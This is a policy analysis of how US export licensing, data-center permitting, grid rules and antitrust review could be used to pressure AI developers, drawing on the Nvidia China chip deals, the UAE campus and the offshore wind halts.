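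Whether a chip export needs a license usually depends more on the destination than on the developer. For most of 2025 and 2026, the regulations nominally required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, but the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, enforced this only for certain countries and for companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). In practice, a server needed a license to go to Abu Dhabi but not to Norway.

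The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mainly targets exports that could add to another country's military potential. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also considers foreign policy, which can include a war, a trade negotiation or an investment pledge. When a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) asks for approval, BIS decides case by case, weighing American security and foreign policy interests and the company's record of compliance.

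Officials can impose heavy costs on a company by delaying a license without ever denying it. Licenses for the data centers that Microsoft and OpenAI planned in the UAE could take months and often ran late, according to the Wall Street Journal report *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, published in Hindustan Times. If a company has borrowed $1 billion at 6 percent to build a data center, each three months of waiting costs it $15 million in interest on top of any lost sales, and the chips it ordered get older. The company has no denial to appeal, and it may not know whether the official is busy, worried or hostile.

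### Nvidia's China sales

Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the administration halted H20 sales to China anyway, along with those of the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). AMD wrote off $800 million, mostly because of the controls.

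In July both companies announced that Washington would let them resume sales to China. The condition became public in August, when Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that the companies had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from those sales to secure their licenses. Trump confirmed the deal and said he had originally wanted 20 percent, according to AP's *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025). HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* cited an estimate that Nvidia would have sold about $23 billion of H20s without the ban, which would have meant a payment of $3.45 billion.

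The administration had stopped the sales over national security, and paying the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a respectable argument for allowing the sales, that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. But that argument would be just as strong if the government took no share of the revenue. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained that the deal made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

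On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance, and that the government would take 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for such licenses with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. It may ship to China and Macau no more than half of what it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

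The testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25 percent. A Taiwanese factory makes the H200, but only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review. Shipments to China from anywhere else still face presumed denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia therefore has to import the chips into the United States, paying a 25 percent tariff that Trump proclaimed on January 14, before exporting them to China.

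Very few chips reached Chinese data centers. By mid-May Commerce had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing also required its own approval for each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

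Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. The figure covers the whole Hopper family of chips, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had lost his job the week before. *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributed the H200 approval to his close relationship with Trump.

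The Commerce Department restricted the chips for a stated security reason, and the White House then found that it could charge for an exception. None of this was punishment for refusing a government demand. The 2025 halt affected AMD as well as Nvidia, and neither company is known to have refused a demand beforehand.

### Whether the government may charge for a license

The 2018 Act provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The 15 percent deal looks like a plain violation. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not mention the payment. That would make the violation harder to prove, but it would not make the deal lawful, since the companies agreed to pay in order to get the licenses. The White House said in August 2025 that Commerce was still working out whether the deal was legal,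 according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*. The State Department charges arms manufacturers a fee, but under a separate statute, and the amount does not depend on what they sell.

The 25 percent arrangement is better disguised because Trump imposed it as a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted charges under that law in 1976. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs and most other domestic uses, so the tariff may fall on little besides chips bound for China, which enter the country only because Commerce requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) suggested that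 a court might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

The administration has some answers. The tariff could still apply to a few chips for domestic use, and Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in America, which is the sort of result Section 232 is meant to encourage. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs.

The Constitution separately forbids any tax on exports. The Supreme Court has applied this ban to taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exported goods, though it allows general taxes that also fall on exporters. The government can point out that it collects the 25 percent when the chips enter the United States, not when they leave. A challenger would reply that chips stopping in the United States for a test on their way to China are already in the course of export. The tariff also doesn't resemble a permissible inspection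 fee, because it rises with the value of the chips.

The fee ban seems to be the best ground for a challenge. Its phrase "in connection with" naturally covers a charge that officials collect under another statute as the price of a license. But the Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting that phrase, and the companies that pay have little reason to seek one, because if Nvidia won, Commerce could go back to denying the licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

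An analysis in Lawfare argued that others could sue, including AI companies whose Chinese rivals get the chips and American customers whose orders arrive late. They would have to show that particular licenses had hurt them, which is difficult while Beijing keeps most of the chips in Hong Kong. An AI company would also be suing the department that decides its suppliers' license applications.

The ban covers only fees. It probably would not apply if an official asked for a factory in Ohio, a change of ownership or a new contract term in exchange for a license, because no money would go to the government. An AI developer told to accept "all lawful uses" before its chips could ship would have to rely on the Constitution instead, and it is uncertain whether the Constitution protects a refusal to sell on the government's terms. Nvidia's case shows that officials will bargain over an approval they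 had justified on security grounds, and that one of the world's most valuable companies chose to pay rather than sue, but it does not show that officials would require an AI developer to accept such terms.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The United States and the UAE agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI. The centerpiece of the agreement is a planned 5-gigawatt campus of data centers in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national-security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, is building a 1-gigawatt part of the campus for OpenAI. Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners in that part, called Stargate UAE.

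Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reports that construction was well under way by October 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, although the US government had not yet settled the export rules for the chips. Without an export license, the building could have been left empty.

Commerce approved the first large batch in November. The licenses allowed up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 systems, or their equivalent, for the UAE and the same number for Saudi Arabia, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*, a Russian trade report. G42 must run the chips under a security and compliance system approved under BIS guidelines. ServerNews also reported that G42 had earlier agreed to stop working with China as part of the arrangements for an investment by Microsoft.

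The Emiratis have tied the campus to investment in America. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to match in the United States whatever his company built at home, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). G42's cloud division, Core42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). Those sites fall far short of matching a gigawatt, but the UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, in AI and much else.

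In July 2026 Commerce went much further and moved the UAE into a group of close allies for export purposes, where it is the only member outside the international export-control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*. The Emirati government, G42 and Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a license, as can eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

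BIS explained the change by citing the UAE's export controls, its help in the war with Iran and its investments in America. The Wall Street Journal described the chips as a reward for the UAE's part in the war, which included dozens of airstrikes. It also noted that Tahnoon and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the 2025 inauguration. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The investment alone does not prove that the chips were a return favor, and the war gave the administration a separate reason for the change. But a company asking for a license could reasonably conclude that the government considers more than its security record.

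The July rule removed a source of federal leverage over Microsoft and OpenAI. Both had needed Commerce's approval to equip their planned Emirati data centers, and officials no longer have a routine opportunity to delay their shipments. This protection is not very firm, because BIS can amend the list with immediate effect and without public notice or comment. The rule also leaves in place the restrictions on dangerous uses and users in part 744 of the export regulations, which Lutnick had cited against Anthropic in June.

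G42's position is weaker still, because its approval and Core42's expire on April 6, 2027. Under the rule, both companies must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control specialists said they had never seen such a condition and did not know how to satisfy it. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to Americans. The Journal reported that Emirati officials had indicated that G42 planned to become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi was more likely to try to keep its current status without restructuring.

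That dispute could hurt OpenAI even if OpenAI took no part in it. A shipment is license-free only if the recipient and every user of the chips are on the approved list. If G42's approval lapsed, chips delivered to it for OpenAI's part of the campus would need a license again, even if OpenAI were still on the list.

### The rules since November 2026

The Biden administration had tried to replace case-by-case bargaining with a general scheme. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licenses worldwide, with exemptions for 18 close allies and caps on what most other countries could buy, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took another 18 months to repeal it.

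BIS finally restricted remote access to advanced AI chips in an interim rule released on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. The rule is mostly about China. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H200s supply. The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data center in an allied country takes on a large Chinese customer, its operator needs authorization even if someone else imported the hardware. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found no exception for American operators.

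The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. For those recipients, monthly reports to BIS suffice, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI developer that rents servers in Singapore from Amazon therefore avoids the license requirement, but one that rents from a Singaporean company depends on that company's supplier getting a license.

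BIS can impose the data-center restriction on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic's models, if it sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will serve Chinese customers. It is unclear whether BIS had authority to issue the entire rule, because Congress has not enacted the remote-access bill that the House passed in January. WilmerHale noted a sign of disagreement inside the administration, because BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A company on good terms with Commerce may therefore also need support elsewhere in the administration.

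A separate program rewards exporters. Under a July 2025 executive order, Commerce invites groups of companies to propose packages of American chips, models and applications for foreign buyers. The packages it selects can receive federal help such as loans and diplomatic support, but participants must still comply with export controls. Officials could pass over a group because it included a developer they disliked, and the group would have trouble proving that was the reason.

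The main bill to limit the president's discretion is H.R. 6875, which would bar licenses for certain chips to China and other "countries of concern" unless Congress approved them by joint resolution. It would have stopped the H200 bargain. But it would limit only the president's power to grant licenses, and an AI developer that had refused a demand would worry about his power to withhold them. Such a company would benefit more from a rule that treated applications as approved if the government did not answer by a deadline. Unless the bill passes first, it will lapse when the outgoing Congress ends in early January.

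### Which developers a license could squeeze

Suppose a developer wants to use 10,000 chips in a country to which chip exports require a license. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, which ships the servers to a data-center company, which rents the computing power to the developer. If the license application stalls, the developer sees only a late delivery. Because it did not apply for the license, it receives no decision and might be unable to challenge one in court.

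Nvidia would have little commercial reason to fight on that developer's behalf while its order backlog lasts, because chips that cannot go to one customer will go to another. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Kress said the backlog was so long that total revenue would not suffer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

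OpenAI is the most clearly exposed abroad, because a gigawatt of its planned capacity is in Abu Dhabi and the approval its host holds is about to expire. Google and Meta run their own data centers, many of them in countries where American companies need no chip license, and both, like xAI, are approved by name for the UAE. Developers do not publish enough about where their models run to show what share of their computing is overseas. Data centers in the UAE are also at risk of attack. Strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's facilities there, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data it had held in only one of its zones.

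Anthropic is missing from the July list, which BIS published two weeks after Lutnick lifted the order against Anthropic's models. BIS gave no reason for the omission. It may only mean that Anthropic had no Emirati data center to equip, though the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which are both on the list, but a shipment would lose its exemption if BIS counted Anthropic as a user of the chips. Anthropic could ask to join the list, and Lutnick would then have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

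Chips that these companies install in the United States need no export license and are exempt from the tariff. Trump could withdraw that exemption, but doing so to pressure one company would raise costs for the whole industry. Privately telling Nvidia whose orders to fill first would be more precise, but under *Vullo* it would be illegal if the aim was to punish speech. There is no evidence that anyone has tried it.

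There is also no public evidence that Commerce has used its power to withhold a chip license because an AI developer refused a demand. Commerce does not normally publish license applications, so the best sign of punishment would be one developer's suppliers waiting for months while a rival's suppliers got approval for the same country. That comparison has become harder to make in the UAE because the July rule removed eight of the most likely applicants from the licensing process.

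## Electricity, land and permits for data centers

An AI developer that installs its chips in the United States avoids export licensing, but it still needs a site, permits and an enormous amount of electricity. Counties, utilities and state agencies make most of the decisions about these. A president firmly controls only a few of those decisions, and a developer can often pick a site where the president controls almost none.

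### Who decides what

| What a large data center needs | Who usually decides | What a president can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building approval | County or city | Almost nothing |
| Electric service and rates | Utility and state commission | Very little |
| Use of interstate transmission lines | Regional grid operator, under federal rules | Appoint the federal commissioners; have the energy secretary propose rules to them |
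| Air permits for generators | State agency | Direct the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets standards and can object to some permits |
| Permission to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Direct the Corps, within the Clean Water Act |
| Environmental review | The federal agency whose decision triggers it | Speed it up or slow it down |
| A site on federal land | Energy, Interior or Defense Department | Offer or withhold the lease |

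Suppose a company wants to build a 500-megawatt data center campus on farmland in Ohio. Local officials decide whether the zoning allows it. The utility has to agree to serve it, on terms that state regulators oversee. Ohio's environmental agency issues the air permit for the backup generators under an EPA-approved program.

The company needs the Army Corps' approval only if it wants to fill a stream or wetland that the Clean Water Act covers, and the Supreme Court narrowed the Act's coverage in 2023. The Corps also approves small fills in advance through "nationwide permits", so a company can often avoid a lengthy application by changing where it puts a building. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their own major decisions, so it doesn't require a study of a campus that needs no federal permit, money or land.

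The EPA has one stronger power on private land. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the agency may stop construction of a major pollution source when the state has approved unreasonably weak pollution controls. But the EPA would have to defend that finding with evidence about emissions, and a developer's views on military AI would be irrelevant.

Some developers build their own power plants to avoid waiting for the utility. This can make them more dependent on the federal government, because an interstate gas pipeline needs federal approval and a reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

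### Faster permits and federal sites

Trump has mostly used his share of this authority to help the industry. His executive order of July 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI facilities that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, along with the power equipment and chips they depend on. The order directed agencies to find more categories of project that can skip a full environmental review. It also directed the EPA to revise air and water rules, the Army to consider whether data centers needed their own nationwide wetlands permit, and the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

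A looser air rule or a new nationwide permit helps every developer, including one that has quarreled with the Pentagon. Officials have more room for favoritism with money and land, because they choose who gets them. Under the order, the Interior and Energy departments must consult Commerce, which restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, about which project sponsors receive sites. The Pentagon may lease land on military bases by competition. The order also says it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials passed over would have to sue under another law.

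The Energy Department identified 16 of its properties as possible data center sites in April 2025 and later selected four to pursue, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. In July 2026 it chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government once made material for nuclear weapons. Amentum would build a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generating capacity, using gas at first and nuclear later. The company does not yet have a final lease.

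Later that month the department selected the investment firm Brookfield for a 1.8-gigawatt campus at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The power company NextEra would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation there. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026) puts the cost of the whole complex at $100 billion, about 70 percent of it for servers, chips and other equipment. The department had announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March.

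Amentum and Brookfield do not develop AI models, and Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the Paducah site in July, so a frontier AI company would probably be a tenant. As landowner, the Energy Department could ask for a say over tenants when it negotiates the lease. That would give it some influence over AI companies, but not soon, since it expects construction to finish in 2031, two years after Trump's term ends. Kentucky's utility regulators must also approve the power agreement, even though the land is federal.

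### The rule on connecting large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to consider rules for connecting "large loads", generally customers that need more than 20 megawatts, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). The secretary can propose a rule to FERC, but the commissioners decide whether to adopt it.

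Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC did not give the administration everything it wanted. Instead of writing one national rule, FERC ordered six regional grid operators on June 18, 2026, to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026) in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

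FERC has also restrained grid operators. In October it rejected most of a plan by PJM, the country's largest, to curtail power to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that the commission said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

All six grid operators have filed proposals, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals differ by region on how much a developer must pay and how often the operator may cut the developer's power, and they leave retail service, siting and rates to the states. PJM wants to study new data centers and power plants together in a 12-month process. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, PJM asked FERC to decide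 within 120 days of its November 16 filing but does not expect to open the first application window until late November 2027.

These rules will affect how quickly every AI company can expand, but they would be a poor way to punish a single company. They apply to all large customers in a region, and federal law forbids undue discrimination in transmission service. A hostile administration would have to persuade the commissioners to treat one data center worse than an identical one nearby, and then defend that decision in a court of appeals.

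### The stop-work orders against offshore wind

The Trump administration has halted energy projects that were already approved, though not data centers. Revolution Wind, a 704-megawatt wind farm off Rhode Island owned equally by the Danish company Ørsted and Skyborn Renewables, received federal approval in 2023. On August 22, 2025, the Interior Department's ocean energy bureau ordered construction to stop, citing national-security concerns without explaining them in detail. The project was about 80 percent complete, with 45 of its 65 turbines installed, according to Fox Business' *Federal judge hands Trump admin loss on offshore wind crackdown*. Judge Royce Lamberth let work resume a month later.

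On December 22 the Interior Department suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other offshore projects. It cited new classified information from the Pentagon about turbines interfering with radar. The Pentagon had cleared all five projects during permitting, according to The Maritime Executive's *Revolution Wind Receives Court Injunction Against Trump's Stop-Work Order* (2026).

The developers told the court that the second halt was costing them about $1.44 million a day. Installing the last turbines would take at least 41 days, and the specialized ship doing the work might leave after February 22. Lamberth ruled for them on January 12, 41 days before that date. By then the halt had lasted three weeks and, by the developers' figure, had cost about $30 million.

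Lamberth accepted that the bureau may suspend work for national security, but only in an emergency and only if a complete stop is the only way to prevent a specific harm. He pointed out that officials had learned of the classified information in November but waited until late December to act. "I'm not persuaded that any such emergency exists in this case," he said, according to Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026). Judge Lin drew a similar inference from Hegseth's willingness to keep using Claude for six months.

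Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had made the government's case harder to defend by telling television interviewers, on the day of the suspension, that offshore wind was expensive, unreliable, dependent on foreign equipment and harmful to ocean life. Lamberth said he was troubled by these remarks, which had nothing to do with radar, according to MarineLink's *US Judge Rules Orsted Can Resume Work on Offshore Project*. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reported that judges in other wind cases also doubted the security claim, and that some suggested the government was not making it in good faith.

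Revolution Wind began delivering power in March 2026 and installed its last turbine in September. The government then tried a third approach: in effect, it stopped defending its own permit in court. An environmental group had sued Interior and Revolution Wind over the project's approval. On October 9 the Justice Department asked the judge to rule for the group on some claims against federal agencies and to send the construction plan back to Interior for another review, according to WindAction's *Trump Administration asks court to let it re-evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. If the judge agrees, the finished $6.2 billion wind farm could spend months or years without a secure approval.

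Trump had campaigned against wind turbines in general, and the administration probably issued these orders because it disliked the industry, whether or not its concern about radar had merit. The orders were not punishment for a refusal, as nobody has reported that Ørsted rejected a government demand.

An AI company could still learn from what happened to Ørsted. Finished permits did not protect its project from officials who wanted to stop it, and those officials returned with a new argument each time they lost. The developers had to answer a classified assessment they could not see. They won fairly quickly, but a court order could not recover the lost weeks. A developer with billions of dollars of chips waiting in a warehouse would be in a similar position.

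The main difference is that offshore wind farms stand in federal waters on federal leases, where Interior's regulations let it suspend operations. It has no such power on private land. The Corps can suspend a wetlands permit, but that matters much less once the company has filled the wetland and put up the building. The Energy Department's sites are a closer comparison, because the government will be the landlord. A developer there might even be worse off than Ørsted. If the department stopped work under a lease clause, the developer might have only a contract claim, for which the Court of Federal Claims would normally award money rather than order the department to let construction continue.

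Data centers also differ politically from wind turbines. Trump calls wind turbines ugly and expensive, but he has made building data centers a national priority. Halting one would contradict that policy and anger the unions, utilities and local officials who backed the project.

### The Texas pause

A governor can stop data centers that a president wants built. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to suspend new data center connections until they had audited the applicants. FERC has little authority over ERCOT because the Texas operator's grid is mostly separate from those of other states. Applicants had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requested power, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data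 centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed the study that would have allocated power to the first group of projects.

Many of those requests were speculative, and the pause covered fewer projects than the total suggests. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centers could face delays. Projects that generated their own power were exempt, as were those outside ERCOT's territory, such as in El Paso. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers too, as Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) described. That order removed much of the exemption for projects that generated their own power, because a company with its own gas turbines still needs an air permit.

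The audit showed how well this kind of leverage works. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that when the utility commission earlier asked 377 data center companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied. Abbott then made answers a condition of connecting to the grid, and by November 5, ERCOT had heard from 93 percent of the 465 projects it contacted. He was asking about matters that bear directly on whether the grid can serve these companies, whereas a demand to drop limits on military AI would have no such connection to electricity. He also asked who owned and controlled each project, which a less even-handed governor could use to single out particular companies.

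The environmental agency resumed work on permits in November, after Abbott lost reelection. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first known approvals was an air permit for a $24 billion data center that SpaceX, the parent of xAI, plans at its Starbase headquarters. The article gives no indication that the state favored SpaceX. Permitting may pause again, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

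Other places have also paused data centers. New York began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new applications. A developer can avoid any one of these pauses by building in another state, but moving doesn't help against a president. States can also limit what a president can offer, since a federal site may be worth very little without state approval for its electricity.

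### Landlords and owners

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity and has committed to renting much more, so most of the permits for that capacity are in other companies' names. If the Army Corps of Engineers refused to let Amazon fill a wetland for a new campus, Amazon would have less capacity for all its customers, including federal agencies. Amazon could still give Anthropic servers elsewhere. The refusal would therefore hurt many companies that had done nothing to offend the government, but might barely affect Anthropic.

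But an AI company that rents can be pressured through its landlord. An official could tell Amazon that its permits would move faster if it did less business with Anthropic. *Vullo* forbids that if the purpose is to punish speech, but a landlord with many pending applications might prefer to say nothing and give the next building to another tenant. A campus designed for one AI developer is also easier to target, because a delay mainly hurts that developer.

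Google, Meta and xAI build data centers for themselves, so officials can see exactly which company they would hurt by denying land or a permit. Google and Meta have many sites and can move some work between them. A company that puts its next generation of computing on one or two campuses has fewer alternatives, particularly if it needs federal land or a large wetlands permit.

Even then, withholding a permit works slowly. Existing data centers keep running when an agency refuses to approve a new one, and the developer may not run short of computing capacity for a year or more. By contrast, Lutnick's export letter took Anthropic's best models off the market the same evening. Withholding a wetlands permit is therefore of little use to an official who wants a company to change its mind within days, but it might suit one who is content to weaken the company over several years.

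No one has publicly identified a case in which a federal or state agency withheld a data center permit because an AI developer refused a government demand. The lack of known cases is somewhat stronger evidence that none has occurred than it is for export licenses, which Commerce handles in confidence. The Corps announces applications for individual permits and invites public comment, and many state and local approvals require notices or hearings. Neighbors, contractors and reporters would have a good chance of noticing if one company's project stalled while similar ones went ahead, though they would still have to find out why.

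## Antitrust investigations and merger review

American companies cannot complete a large acquisition without going through the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whereas a developer that is denied a federal permit can often build somewhere else. The two agencies can also investigate a company that is not seeking their approval for anything.

### How merger review works

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before closing most deals worth more than about $134 million (the 2026 threshold). One agency reviews the deal, and the companies usually have to wait 30 days, after which most deals go ahead.

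If the agency has doubts, it sends a "second request" for internal documents and data before the 30 days run out. Complying often takes months, and the companies cannot close until 30 days after they have substantially complied. They usually promise to wait even longer, because an agency that is short of time may sue.

The agency can close its investigation, accept a settlement or sue. In court it has to show that the merger may substantially reduce competition. The agency can still sue years after closing an investigation. The FTC let Facebook (now Meta) buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020.

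Delay can end a deal because merger agreements normally set a date after which either side may walk away. Suppose two companies sign an agreement in January with a one-year deadline and file for review in February. The agency issues a second request in March, and the companies finish answering it in September and promise not to close before December. If the agency sues in December, a judge may need five months to hear the case, but the agreement expires in January. The companies can extend it only if the seller still accepts the price, the lenders are still willing and the target's key engineers have stayed. Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in February 2022, two months after the FTC sued and before any judge had ruled, though regulators abroad had also objected.

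### What an investigation costs

Outside mergers, the agencies usually begin with a civil investigative demand, a subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring one and has to ask a court to enforce it. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that if the agency has enough evidence, it may still sue a company that does not respond (Vasant 2026, *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*). A company that objects to a demand normally has to petition the FTC itself, which puts the petition on the public record.

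Answering FTC demands has become more laborious. Recent demands set minimum standards for the software companies use to sort millions of messages, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Rigorous Requirements On Using AI-Assisted Review Or Technology-Assisted Review*. The software must find at least 75% of the relevant messages, and no more than 25% of the messages a company hands over may be irrelevant. The company may not start training the software until it has collected the files of every employee on the list. If it uses AI, it must also give the FTC its prompts, which some companies regard as confidential legal work.

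A large investigation can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, but other effects may matter more to a frontier AI company. Its safety engineers have to explain old incidents instead of working on the next model. Executives testify under oath, and their testimony can help others who are suing the company. A company that is selling shares has to tell investors about the investigation, usually without being able to say when it will end.

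### How far the president controls the agencies

The president has always been able to dismiss the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, but Congress had allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026).

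The Supreme Court upheld the firings 6–3 on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. He considered the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue in federal court to be executive. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners, but the same day it upheld similar protection for Federal Reserve governors.

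The ruling probably applies to dozens of other commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The paper lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission among those whose members have similar protection from removal. A president who wanted to delay a grid connection for one company's data center could therefore probably replace the commissioners who objected.

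The FTC has five seats but only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Senators questioned them about their independence in April, Lima-Strong (2026) reported in *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*. The agency called itself "the Trump-Vance FTC" in its written testimony for that hearing, *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the two men voted in October to demand pricing information from nine companies, in orders that call AI "Super Intelligence", as Trump does. With no Democratic commissioners left, nobody inside the agency has much reason to publish a dissent if an investigation looks political.

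Trump also directed the FTC, by executive order, to explain how the law against unfair or deceptive practices applies to AI models, according to the law firm Proskauer. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC's proposed statement would restrict speech based on viewpoint and force developers to publish disclaimers. EFF argued that every model reflects its developers' choices, so no "unaltered" version exists for the FTC to make them restore. If the FTC adopts the statement, it will have a reason to question developers about how they train their models to answer, which is close to the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

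### Political terms in merger approvals

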